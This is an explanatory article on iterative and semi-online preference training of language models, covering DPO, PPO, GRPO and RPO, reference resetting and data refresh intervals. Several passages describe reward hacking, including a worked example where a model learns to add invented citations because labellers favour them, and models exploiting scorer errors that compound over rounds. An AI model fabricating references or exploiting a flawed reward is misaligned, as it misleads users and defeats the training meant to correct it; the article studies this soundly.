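# Iteratively refreshed training data: between offline and online alignment of language models

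## What do offline, online and on-policy mean when training a language model?

Iterative training on refreshed data adjusts a large language model to human preferences or to some other standard for scoring answers. The current model answers a set of prompts, a person or a program judges the answers, and the developer trains the model on the judged answers. The cycle then repeats with the improved model. This method lies between offline and online training. In offline training, the developer collects all the judged answers before training begins. In online training, the model keeps generating new answers while it trains, in the extreme case a new batch for every small update to its parameters.

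The choice between online and offline training is partly about computation. Online training requires repeatedly sampling from the updated model and scoring the samples. Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) point out in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* that this becomes a burden as models grow. Offline training takes less computation because it reuses the same data, but the quality of the trained model depends on what the dataset contains.

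### The model as a policy

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response $y$ is the product of these:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with learning from rewards, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions is a policy. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, spell out the correspondence: the prompt plus the tokens so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the finished response is the trajectory. Training a policy therefore has two effects. It changes which token is likely at a given point in a text, and it changes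 which points the model is likely to reach at all. The trouble with fixed datasets comes largely from the change in which points the model reaches.

A model that has only been pre-trained on large amounts of text is good at continuing text but unreliable at answering questions. Developers usually address this first with supervised fine-tuning. They collect prompts with good responses, often written by people, and adjust the model's parameters to make those responses more probable. People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one. Most alignment training after the supervised stage builds on such comparisons.

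### From preference pairs to a reward

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard procedure for collecting preference data. The fine-tuned model generates two responses to the same prompt, and a human labeller picks the better one. This produces a preference pair, which consists of the prompt $x$, the preferred response $y_w$ and the dispreferred response $y_l$.

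To turn choices into scores one needs an assumption about how people choose. The common one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which every response has a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and the probability of a preference depends on the difference between two scores:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

with $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal scores make the choice a coin toss. A lead of 1 makes the better response win 73% of the time, a lead of 3 about 95%. Adding the same amount to the scores of all responses to a prompt changes nothing, a fact that becomes useful below.

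A reward model is a network trained to estimate these scores. It typically starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, and training minimises $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the collected pairs. It is trained on a finite number of comparisons between one particular model's responses, so its scores may be less reliable on very different text. Some tasks need no reward model. For mathematics problems with known answers, *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) takes the reward from a program that marks the model's final answer right or wrong by comparing it with the reference answer.

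### The objective and its optimum

Simply maximising the reward would push the policy towards whatever text the reward model happens to overrate. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

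The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over responses drawn from $\pi$, of $\log \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they become more different, and $\beta$ sets how strongly it is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues write that the penalty keeps the policy near the text on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

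This problem has an exact solution. Define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

where $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. For each prompt, a little algebra turns the objective into $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) + \beta\log Z(x)$. The term with $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero exactly when $\pi = \pi^*$. So the best policy is the reference policy with every response reweighted by the exponential of its reward. With $\beta = 0.1$, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies a response's relative odds by 2.7, and an advantage of 0.5 multiplies them by almost 150.

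This formula does not depend on where the training responses came from. Given the same true rewards, and judged examples of every possible response, offline and online training would have the same target. In practice the rewards come from a small sample of judged responses, so the choice of responses in that sample matters a great deal.

### DPO, PPO and GRPO

Computing $\pi^*$ directly is hopeless, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, gets around this by solving the formula for the reward:

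$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $\log Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is the probability of a human choice written entirely in terms of policies. Now put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, and let $h_\theta(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ measure how much more probable it makes a response than the reference policy does. Maximising the likelihood of the observed choices then gives the DPO loss:

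$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)\big]\Big),$$

averaged over the pairs. There is no separate reward model, and the model need not generate anything during training. The quantity $\beta h_\theta$ serves as an implicit reward.

Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other, with a weight that depends on how wrongly the implicit reward orders the pair. At the start, when $\pi_\theta = \pi_{\text{ref}}$, the weight is one half for every pair. It shrinks as the policy learns to separate the responses, so a pair already ordered correctly by a wide margin contributes almost nothing. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a cruder loss without this weighting, the model's summaries became one word repeated dozens of times. The weighted loss still constrains only the gap between the two responses'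 implicit rewards. It can fall while both responses become less probable, and the lost probability then goes to text that nobody has judged. Lanchantin and colleagues note more generally that DPO does not guarantee how much a lower loss raises the expected reward.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, works on the reward directly. The current policy generates a batch of data, and the algorithm then makes several passes over that batch before it discards it. For each action PPO estimates an advantage $\hat A_t$, which measures how much better things went than expected, with a second network (the value model) supplying the expectation. It then maximises

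$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the version that generated the batch. The ratio $\rho_t$, an importance weight, starts at 1 and drifts as the parameters change. Clipping removes any gain from pushing it further than $\epsilon$ (0.2, say) in the direction that the advantage favours. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with a random policy at 0 and the best result at 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average score of 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a KL penalty. Reusing a batch without some such brake was worse than not training.

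Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops the value model. It samples several responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the expectation. If one response in a group of four is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the average is 0.25, so the correct response has an advantage of 0.75 and each of the others has −0.25. *AgentMath* (2025), a system for mathematical reasoning with tools, also divides by the group's standard deviation, giving advantages of about 1.7 and −0.6, and leaves out the KL penalty. Lanchantin and colleagues only subtract the mean and keep the penalty. In both versions, the model learns nothing from a group in which every response earns the same reward.

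### Offline is not the same as off-policy

People often confuse two distinctions. Offline and online describe whether the dataset is renewed, while on-policy and off-policy describe whether the responses come from the exact version of the model that the developer is updating. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use "off-policy" for any learning from data that another policy collected, and they stress that off-policy algorithms often keep collecting new data as they learn. An algorithm can therefore be both off-policy and online. Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, first divide methods into offline and online, then divide the online ones into on-policy and off-policy.

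When a model trains on answers it generated fifty updates ago, its training is online because new answers from intermediate versions keep arriving, but its data are off-policy because its parameters have changed since it generated them. Offline data can also be on-policy at the start of training. In the original DPO recipe, the pairs come from the fine-tuned model and training starts from that same model, so the first update uses on-policy data. The data are off-policy from the second update on.

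Developers who download a public preference dataset do not get even that one on-policy update, since another model usually wrote the responses. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first training the reference policy on the dataset's preferred responses, which brings it closer to the data.

Confusingly, researchers also apply these names to algorithms. They call DPO an offline method because Rafailov and colleagues designed it for a fixed dataset, but its loss can be computed on any pair of responses, regardless of their source or age. Lanchantin and colleagues used the same DPO loss on data they never renewed and on data they renewed at every update. They kept GRPO strictly on-policy, arguing that the justification for PPO's reuse of slightly old data does not carry over to the way GRPO computes advantages.

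### How a fixed dataset drifts away from the model

Suppose a model answers a medical question in one of three styles: briefly (60% of the time), in detail (38%), or in detail with an invented citation (2%). The numbers are made up, but the arithmetic follows the optimum above. A developer samples 100 pairs of answers and has people label them. About four of the 200 answers contain an invented citation, and only one or two pairs compare such an answer with a detailed one that lacks the citation. The labellers like detail, do not check the references, and prefer the answer with the citation in those pairs.

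Suppose DPO training on these pairs ends with implicit rewards of 0 for brief answers, $2\beta$ for detailed ones and $4\beta$ for those with a citation. The reweighting factors are then 1, $e^2 \approx 7.4$ and $e^4 \approx 55$. After normalisation, the model answers briefly about 13% of the time, in detail 62%, and with an invented citation 24%.

The dataset, meanwhile, is what it was. It contains four examples of a style that now makes up a quarter of the model's output, and one or two comparisons that bear on whether this style is any good. Most of its pairs concern brief answers, which the model has nearly stopped giving. A hundred new pairs from the updated model would contain about thirty comparisons between detailed answers with and without an invented citation, and a labeller who looked up a few of the references could reverse the verdict. (If the labellers still did not look, new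 data would entrench the mistake. Renewal puts the right answers before the judge and does nothing for the judge's eyesight.)

Something similar happens inside a single response. The model continues from the tokens it has already produced, so one unusual token can lead to a passage unlike anything in the training data, where further mistakes are more likely. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with a result from imitation learning. Suppose a policy learns from perfect labels, has error rate $\epsilon$ on the states in its training data, and acts for $H$ steps. The best general bound on its expected number of mistakes grows with $H^2\epsilon$ if the training states came from another policy, but with $H\epsilon$ if they came from its own behaviour. For a response of 500 tokens and an error rate of one in a thousand, that is 250 against 0.5, constants aside. These are worst-case bounds, and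 an actual language model may do far better than 250, but they show that even perfect labels can be of limited help when they are attached to states from another policy.

### Four set-ups on one line

How often the sampling policy is renewed can be expressed as a single number. Lanchantin and colleagues let $s$ be the number of parameter updates between two synchronisations, the moments at which the model that generates responses receives the latest parameters of the model in training. Offline training is $s = \infty$ and fully online training is $s = 1$. The common set-ups fall between or at these ends:

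| Data renewed | Refresh interval | Updates with on-policy data | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | $s = \infty$ | At most the first | DPO on a fixed dataset |
| A few times | A full round of training | At most the first of each round | Iterative DPO, ReST |
| Every few updates | From a handful to about a hundred | One in every $s$ | Semi-online DPO with $s$ = 5, 10 or 100 |
| Every update | $s = 1$ | All | Online DPO and GRPO as Lanchantin and colleagues ran them |

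The number of renewals varies widely between methods. In their experiments on following open-ended instructions, Lanchantin and colleagues trained for 1,500 updates, so $s = 5$ means about 300 renewals and $s = 10$ about 150. ReST, the method of Gulcehre and colleagues, used at most two rounds of generation in its main experiments on machine translation. Longer intervals let the generating machines produce many responses in parallel without waiting for the next update.

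Training is on-policy throughout only when $s = 1$. *BPO* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction between on-policy training and other online training. By this strict standard, PPO belongs one row higher in the table, although it is known as the typical on-policy algorithm. It makes several updates on each batch, and only the first uses data from the current parameters.

Terminology varies most for the methods in the "a few times" row. Gulcehre and colleagues present ReST as an alternative to online methods because each dataset is complete before training on it starts. Winata and colleagues list both ReST and iterative DPO as online methods because the policy being trained generates the new responses. Both descriptions are accurate, since the data is fixed within a round but refreshed between rounds.

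Reinforcement learning researchers called this middle case growing-batch learning long before it was applied to language models. Levine and colleagues trace the term to a 2012 survey by Lange and co-authors, which distinguished it from "pure" batch learning, where the dataset never changes. Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Multi-batch Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as successive rounds in which a fixed policy collects a batch of data before the learner may update the policy for the next round. It suits problems where acting on a half-trained policy is expensive or dangerous. Emedom-Nnamdi, Friesen and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Transfer from Teachers to Learners in Growing-Batch Reinforcement Learning*, add that real applications allow only a limited number of rounds, and that the data are then poorer and less varied than under continual interaction.

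Gulcehre and colleagues applied the term to language models, describing alignment as a growing-batch problem. The word "growing" only loosely fits their own method, ReST. Emedom-Nnamdi and colleagues define the term as adding each new batch to all the earlier ones, whereas each new round of ReST combines fresh samples with the original human-written data and drops the previous round's samples.

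## What happens in one round, and what do several rounds add up to?

Iterative DPO applies the growing-batch scheme to preference pairs: DPO training on one round's pairs produces the model that writes the next round's responses.

### One round, step by step

A round starts with a set of prompts, often tens of thousands. For each prompt, the current model samples $K$ responses, which differ because sampling is random. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) and *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) both use $K = 8$. In the standard recipe, a scorer then rates all $K$ responses. The scorer is usually a reward model, but it can be a person or another language model. The highest-scoring response becomes the preferred response $y_w$, the lowest-scoring becomes the dispreferred response $y_l$, and the rest go unused.

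Keeping only the highest- and lowest-scoring responses makes the two responses in a pair differ more. With eight samples, the chance of getting at least one response from the top tenth of the model's output is 57%, so the preferred response is usually well above the model's average. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) describes the preferred response as coming from a best-of-n policy and the rejected one as coming from a worst-of-n policy, and DPO moves the model towards the best-of-n policy. Using the extremes probably also makes the scorer's ranking more reliable. Responses from one model resemble each other, and *AIPO* (2024) notes that this makes them hard for a reward model to rank accurately. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, instead pair the highest-scoring response with a random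 one.

Scoring eight responses per prompt costs much more with human annotators than with a reward model. Yang and colleagues therefore had annotators compare only two of the eight, selected by the gap between their implicit rewards under DPO. With an automatic scorer in place of the annotator, training on the pairs with the smallest gap produced better models than training on random pairs, while the pairs with the largest gap produced worse ones. A small gap means that the model's implicit rewards barely distinguish the two responses. These rewards ranked about 55% of the small-gap pairs correctly, compared with 63% of the large-gap pairs, so the annotator's label provided more new information on a small-gap pair.

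The model is trained on the finished pairs with ordinary DPO. In Sun and colleagues' first round, 120,000 prompts in batches of 256 gave about 470 updates. They saved the model every 50 updates and kept the version with the best validation score, so the refresh interval was a few hundred updates. The trained model then becomes the sampling policy.

```
Input: first model π_0, scorer r, prompt pool P,
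       rounds T, samples per prompt K

for t = 1, ..., T:
    draw prompts X_t from P                  # (a) new or repeated
    for each x in X_t:
        sample y_1, ..., y_K from π_(t-1)
        score every response with r
        y_w = highest-scoring response
        y_l = lowest-scoring response
        add (x, y_w, y_l) to D_t
    D = D_t                                  # (b) or D_t plus old pairs
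    π = π_(t-1)                              # (c) or restart from π_0
    π_ref = π_(t-1)                          # (d) or keep π_0
    update π on D with the DPO loss, many times
    π_t = π

return π_T
```

The first model $\pi_0$ can have training beyond supervised fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues start the loop from a model already trained with offline DPO on 10,000 examples, reasoning that public preference datasets make such a start easy.

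### Four choices

The comments in the pseudocode mark choices on which published versions of the algorithm differ.

*PILAF* (2025) reuses the whole set of prompts in every round and renews only the responses. *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback* (2024) splits 790,000 mathematics problems into parts and uses about 160,000 per round, because training on all of them in a single round makes it harder to keep the policy from shifting. Where prompts are scarcer, it mixes new ones with the original ones. Sun and colleagues used 100,000 new prompts in their second round, then combined 50,000 new prompts with 50,000 from the first round for their third. When prompts and responses both change, both may contribute to a gain from one round to the next.

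The pseudocode discards old pairs. Keeping them gives more data per round, but the current model then trains on responses it might no longer write.

Most versions continue training from the previous cycle's model, but it is also possible to restart from the initial model each time. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) compares the two approaches in experiments on personality traits, with each cycle's starting model as the reference policy. When every cycle restarted from the initial model, two trained-in traits, a "lucky" persona and a misanthropic one, did not grow stronger over the cycles. This is to be expected, because each restart discards the previous cycle's parameter changes and keeps only their influence on the data.

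Yang and colleagues keep the same reference policy in all rounds, while *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback* and *AIPO* update it every round. This choice is easy to overlook because it takes up one line of code, but it changes which policy the training aims at.

### What resetting the reference does

Suppose that training solves each round exactly, with the same rewards $r$ throughout. The optimum from the previous section, with the last model as reference, gives

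$$\pi_t(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{t-1}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

The sign $\propto$ leaves out the normalising factor. Now replace $\pi_{t-1}$ by the same expression one round earlier, and continue down to the first model. Every round contributes one more factor $\exp(r/\beta)$, so

$$\pi_T(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{T\, r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big) \;=\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta / T}\Big).$$

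The right-hand side is the solution of a single round with penalty strength $\beta/T$. For example, three exact rounds with $\beta = 0.3$ end at the same policy as one exact round with $\beta = 0.1$. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) and *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) both give this result.

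Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, weak, fair and good, with rewards 0, 1 and 2. The first model gives them with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and $\beta$ is 1. The first round multiplies these probabilities by $1$, $e$ and $e^2$, which gives weights of $0.70$, $0.25e \approx 0.68$ and $0.05e^2 \approx 0.37$. Dividing by their sum, 1.75, gives the new probabilities. Each further round multiplies by the same factors again.

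| Rounds | Weak | Fair | Good | Average reward | KL divergence from first model | Same result in one round with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.25 | $\beta = 1$ |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 1.38 | 1.11 | $\beta = 1/2$ |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.78 | 1.75 | 2.00 | $\beta = 1/3$ |

The fair answer's probability first rises and then falls, because the fair answer stops being better than average once the good answer is common. With more rounds, the good answer's probability approaches 1. Resetting the reference removes the limit that $\beta$ would otherwise place on the total change. In the third round, the penalty applies to the model's divergence of 0.16 from the second-round model, although its divergence from the starting model is 2.00. The number of rounds is therefore as important a setting as $\beta$, and reporting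 $\beta$ alone does not fully describe the regularisation.

In practice, rewards differ between rounds because each round estimates them from its own pairs. He, Yuan and Gu (2024) show in *Accelerated Preference Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* that if $r_i$ is the implicit reward learned in round $i$, the final policy is the first reference policy times $\exp\big(\sum_i r_i/\beta\big)$. If rounds add up in this way, it may be possible to reach the same result in fewer of them. After each round, He and colleagues push the log-probabilities further in the direction they just moved, by a fraction $\alpha$ of that movement. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and constant rewards, two rounds give 2.5 rounds' worth of reward. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark on which a language model compares responses with those of a reference model, two accelerated rounds reached a win rate of 37.5%, against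 37.7% for three ordinary ones. This is consistent with rewards adding up across rounds, but it is a single comparison on one 7-billion-parameter model.

### What a fixed reference does

If the reference stays at $\pi_0$, every round has the same target, the exact solution $\pi_0 \exp(r/\beta)$. In the example, this is 0.40/0.39/0.21. Continuing from the last model changes where training starts, and new responses change which comparisons the dataset contains, but neither changes the target.

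Refreshing the data can still improve the estimate. Eight samples include the good answer at least once 34% of the time under the first model and 85% of the time under the target policy. After one successful round, many more of the new pairs therefore provide evidence of how good that answer is, and further training can correct errors caused by too few examples in the first round.

Yang and colleagues kept the reference fixed, and their results are roughly what this account would predict. Additional rounds brought little or no gain when they chose pairs at random, but performance kept improving when they chose the pairs about which the model was least certain. However, they did not design their experiments to test the role of the reference, and imperfect training in the early rounds would also leave room for later gains.

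### Why not take one large step?

Three rounds with $\beta = 1$ may be useful even if they end at the same policy as one round with $\beta = 1/3$, because the single large step may be much harder to carry out.

Huang and colleagues make this argument for REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method from which PPO and GRPO descend. In its simplest form, with a separate adjustable parameter for each answer, REINFORCE changes each parameter in proportion to the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average. For the three answers above, these products are about −0.25, 0.16 and 0.08. The fair answer's parameter increases twice as much as the good one's because the fair answer is more common. Huang and colleagues construct a case in which the best answer starts with a probability of at least one in six and then becomes exponentially rare, even as the average reward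 keeps rising. Once the answer is that rare, it contributes almost nothing to the updates, so recovery takes exponentially many of them. A penalty for moving away from the first model does not prevent this. The penalty must be weak for the policy to get close to the optimum at all, and a weak penalty pulls the policy back only after the best answer has become rare.

Resetting the reference allows a strong penalty in each round, which keeps each step small, but the steps still add up over several rounds. Huang and colleagues prove that, for several algorithms of this type, the number of samples and updates needed grows only polynomially with the difficulty of the problem. The proofs for complete algorithms mostly assume a model that learns weights on fixed features, which is much simpler than training a whole neural network. The authors extend the warning to online DPO with a fixed reference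 because it has the same solution as the penalised objective, but their theorem is about REINFORCE.

### Where the exact calculation fails

In practice, no round ends exactly at its optimum, and if the reference resets, the next round starts from the model that the last one produced. Huang and colleagues show that the rate of improvement for exact rounds still holds, up to a small constant, if every round ends close enough to its target. For the three-answer example and three rounds, their condition allows a KL divergence of only about 0.00004 per round. The condition is sufficient, and training may well succeed with larger errors, but the small allowance shows how quickly a guarantee weakens when errors can accumulate.

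Finite data also limit how many rounds are useful. The bound of He and colleagues on the distance from the optimal reward has two parts. The first shrinks in proportion to $\beta/T$ as the rounds move the policy further. The second comes from estimating rewards on $N$ pairs per round, and it shrinks as $N$ grows but increases with the number of rounds. If each round's dataset is small enough, an additional round can weaken the guarantee.

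The formula also cannot add new answers. It multiplies probabilities, so an answer with probability zero stays at zero after any number of rounds. In practice, an answer with a probability of one in a million is unlikely to become more probable either, because no batch is likely to contain it. Its probability can rise only if training on other responses happens to raise it.

Imperfect scores are a more serious problem, because $T$ multiplies the scorer's errors along with the true rewards. If a reward model overrates an answer by 0.5 and $\beta$ is 1, one round inflates the answer's odds by a factor of 1.6 and three rounds by a factor of 4.5. If each round used new labels with independent errors, the errors would partly cancel out, but an unchanged reward model makes the same errors each time. According to *TPMM-DPO* (2026), noisy preferences shift the model, the shifted model becomes the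 next reference, and the next objective includes the shift from the start.

Finally, the standard way of making pairs does not fit the derivation of DPO. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the better response sometimes loses the comparison, which stops training from widening the gap between the implicit rewards indefinitely. If a reward model always labels the higher-scoring response as better, this never happens, and the DPO loss keeps falling however large the gap becomes. How far the model moves in a round then depends on the learning rate and the number of updates as well as on $\beta$.

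### The four variants of Reward-aware Preference Optimization

Sun and colleagues address this last problem by using the size of the reward gap, not just its sign. For a pair of responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, their method, Reward-aware Preference Optimization (RPO), compares two probabilities:

$$q = \sigma\big(\eta\,[r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)]\big), \qquad p_\theta = \sigma\big(\beta\,[h_\theta(x,y_1) - h_\theta(x,y_2)]\big).$$

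Here $h_\theta$ is the log-ratio between policy and reference from the previous section, and $\eta$ sets the scale of the explicit reward. In the version that Sun and colleagues recommend, the loss is the KL divergence of $p_\theta$ from $q$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RPO}} = q \log\frac{q}{p_\theta} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p_\theta}.$$

It reaches zero when the implicit reward gap equals $\eta$ times the explicit one. In the example, with $\eta = 1$, training should stop widening the implicit gap between the good and the weak answer at 2. If the explicit gap is infinite, $q$ is 1 and the loss becomes $-\log p_\theta$. This is the DPO loss, so DPO treats every preferred response as infinitely better than the other.

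Sun and colleagues run this loss in four ways, which differ in how often the responses and the reference policy change:

| Variant | New responses | New reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| Offline RPO | Never | Never |
| Online RPO | At every update | Never |
| Iterative offline RPO | Once per round | Once per round |
| Iterative online RPO | At every update | Once per round |

Sampling new responses and resetting the reference thus follow separate schedules, and a method can do one each round without the other. The table has no row for sampling new responses each round while keeping the same reference, as Yang and colleagues do. A comparison between offline and iterative offline RPO therefore changes both the responses and the reference.

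Sun and colleagues present iterative offline RPO as a compromise between offline and online training. It takes less computation than online training, and they expect the model to exploit the scorer's weaknesses less because there are usually fewer than ten rounds.

They tested the iterative variants for three rounds on a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. A 340-billion-parameter reward model acted as the true judge, both in training and in evaluation. The numbers are win rates against the model before preference training, on chat prompts like those used in training and on prompts from AlpacaEval:

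| Round | Iterative offline, chat | Iterative online, chat | Iterative offline, AlpacaEval | Iterative online, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.9% | 85.7% | 79.3% | 85.5% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 88.3% | 88.1% | 88.0% |
| 3 | 90.3% | 90.1% | 92.2% | 93.8% |

Both variants improve in every round. Online training has a clear lead after one round, but the win rates are close by the third. Sun and colleagues conclude that the gap shrinks with more rounds. The average rewards support this on the chat prompts, where the online lead falls from 0.16 to 0.08, but on AlpacaEval the lead is about 0.10 in both the first and last rounds. Each 70-billion-parameter result comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

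The design also makes both variants look better because the same judge scores the training responses and determines the winner, so there are no scoring errors to multiply. When Sun and colleagues instead scored the responses with a reward model trained on the preference data, a single stage of online training barely improved on the starting model.

They also argue that updating the reference is better than lowering $\beta$ in a single run, because each new reference is a model whose quality the developer has checked. In the exact calculation both routes lead to the same policy, so any advantage must come from how real training falls short of the optimum. Ackermann and colleagues found such an advantage on a summarisation task, where the two routes reached similar scores on the training reward but updating the reference produced a higher true reward.

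## How often must the data be regenerated?

The results of Sun and colleagues suggest that a developer can train for a few hundred updates before sampling new responses. In most experiments that vary the interval, the first few rounds of new responses bring most of the benefit, and sampling at every update adds little more. The upper limit is harder to determine, because a hundred updates between rounds can suit one training run and destabilise another.

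### A direct test on maths and chat

Lanchantin and colleagues varied the refresh interval $s$ from infinity down to 1. They started every run from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model that Meta had already trained to follow instructions.

For maths, they took problems with known answers from NuminaMath, a public collection. They dropped proofs because a program cannot easily check them, multiple-choice questions because a model can guess the answer, and synthetic problems because their reference answers may be wrong. That left 261,440 problems. They built each preference pair from a randomly chosen correct response and a randomly chosen incorrect one, and skipped problems whose responses were all correct or all incorrect.

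The chat experiments used 1,000 opening messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. An open reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored the responses, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones formed the pair.

The table gives percent accuracy on two sets of maths problems and scores on two chat benchmarks judged by GPT-4o. The AlpacaEval figures are win rates corrected for response length.

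| Training | $s$ | Math500 | NuminaMath test | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | $\infty$ | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | – | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
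| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

On the maths benchmark Math500, offline DPO achieved a little over half of online DPO's improvement, and renewing the data every 100 updates achieved all of it. The standard errors are between 1.1 and 1.6 points, so the four methods that renewed their data are indistinguishable. These errors come from sampling 50 answers to each problem and do not measure how much a second training run would have differed.

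Regenerating the data made a bigger difference in chat. Offline DPO achieved only about a quarter of the online gain on AlpacaEval. With an older version of GPT-4 as the judge, it achieved nearly half (27.3 for the starting model, 53.2 offline, 83.1 online), so the exact share depends on the judge. Intervals of 5 and 10 did about as well as sampling at every update, except on Arena-Hard, where GPT-4o gave the $s = 10$ model 43.0 and the online model 50.4. The older judge scored the two almost equally (59.4 and 60.1). Either an interval of 10 was already starting to hurt performance, or GPT-4o penalized something about that particular model.

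On maths problems, Lanchantin and colleagues also tried pairing every correct response with every incorrect one, adding a loss term that directly raises the probability of the preferred response, and combining the DPO and GRPO losses. None of these changes made a substantial difference. Raising the number of responses per problem from 8 to 12 did not improve GRPO either. For this model and these problems, renewing the data at all mattered more than the choice of loss.

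### Why 100 updates were too many for chat

The chat column has no result for $s = 100$ because Lanchantin and colleagues found training at that interval too unstable. The same number of updates had quite different effects in the two tasks.

Each maths update used 64 problems, so 100 updates used 6,400, about 2.5% of the collection, and no problem was used more than once before the next renewal. Each chat update used 32 prompts out of only 1,000, so 32 updates made a full pass over the data. At $s = 100$ the model would have trained on the same prompts about three times, each time with responses from the same outdated sampling policy, which is close to offline training on a very small dataset.

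The chat settings probably also let the model move further with each update. The penalty strength $\beta$ was 0.01 in chat and 0.1 in maths. A pair's weight in the DPO loss falls from 50% to about 12% once $\beta$ times the gap between the two responses' log-ratios reaches 2, which takes a gap of 20 in maths and 200 in chat.

The optimiser settings differed too. Adam, the standard algorithm for turning gradients into parameter changes, divides each parameter's average gradient by its typical size plus a small constant. If the constant is tiny, Adam takes steps of roughly constant size even where the gradient is almost zero and consists mostly of noise. Lanchantin and colleagues saw frequent sudden divergence in DPO training and found that a larger constant reduced it. They used $10^{-4}$ in maths but $10^{-8}$ in chat. (They also capped the chat gradients more tightly, which may have worked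 in the opposite direction.)

They did not try $s = 100$ in chat with the maths settings or with more prompts, so we cannot tell which difference was decisive. Still, the rule "renew every 100 updates" clearly does not carry over from one task to another. A better rule would be based on how much the model has changed since it generated the data.

### Response length and entropy

Renewing the data was not enough to keep training stable. In the maths runs, Lanchantin and colleagues updated the reference policy whenever they updated the sampling policy. When they left the reference fixed, online DPO's responses collapsed to a very short length and the validation reward fell. Faster training also raised the risk of instability.

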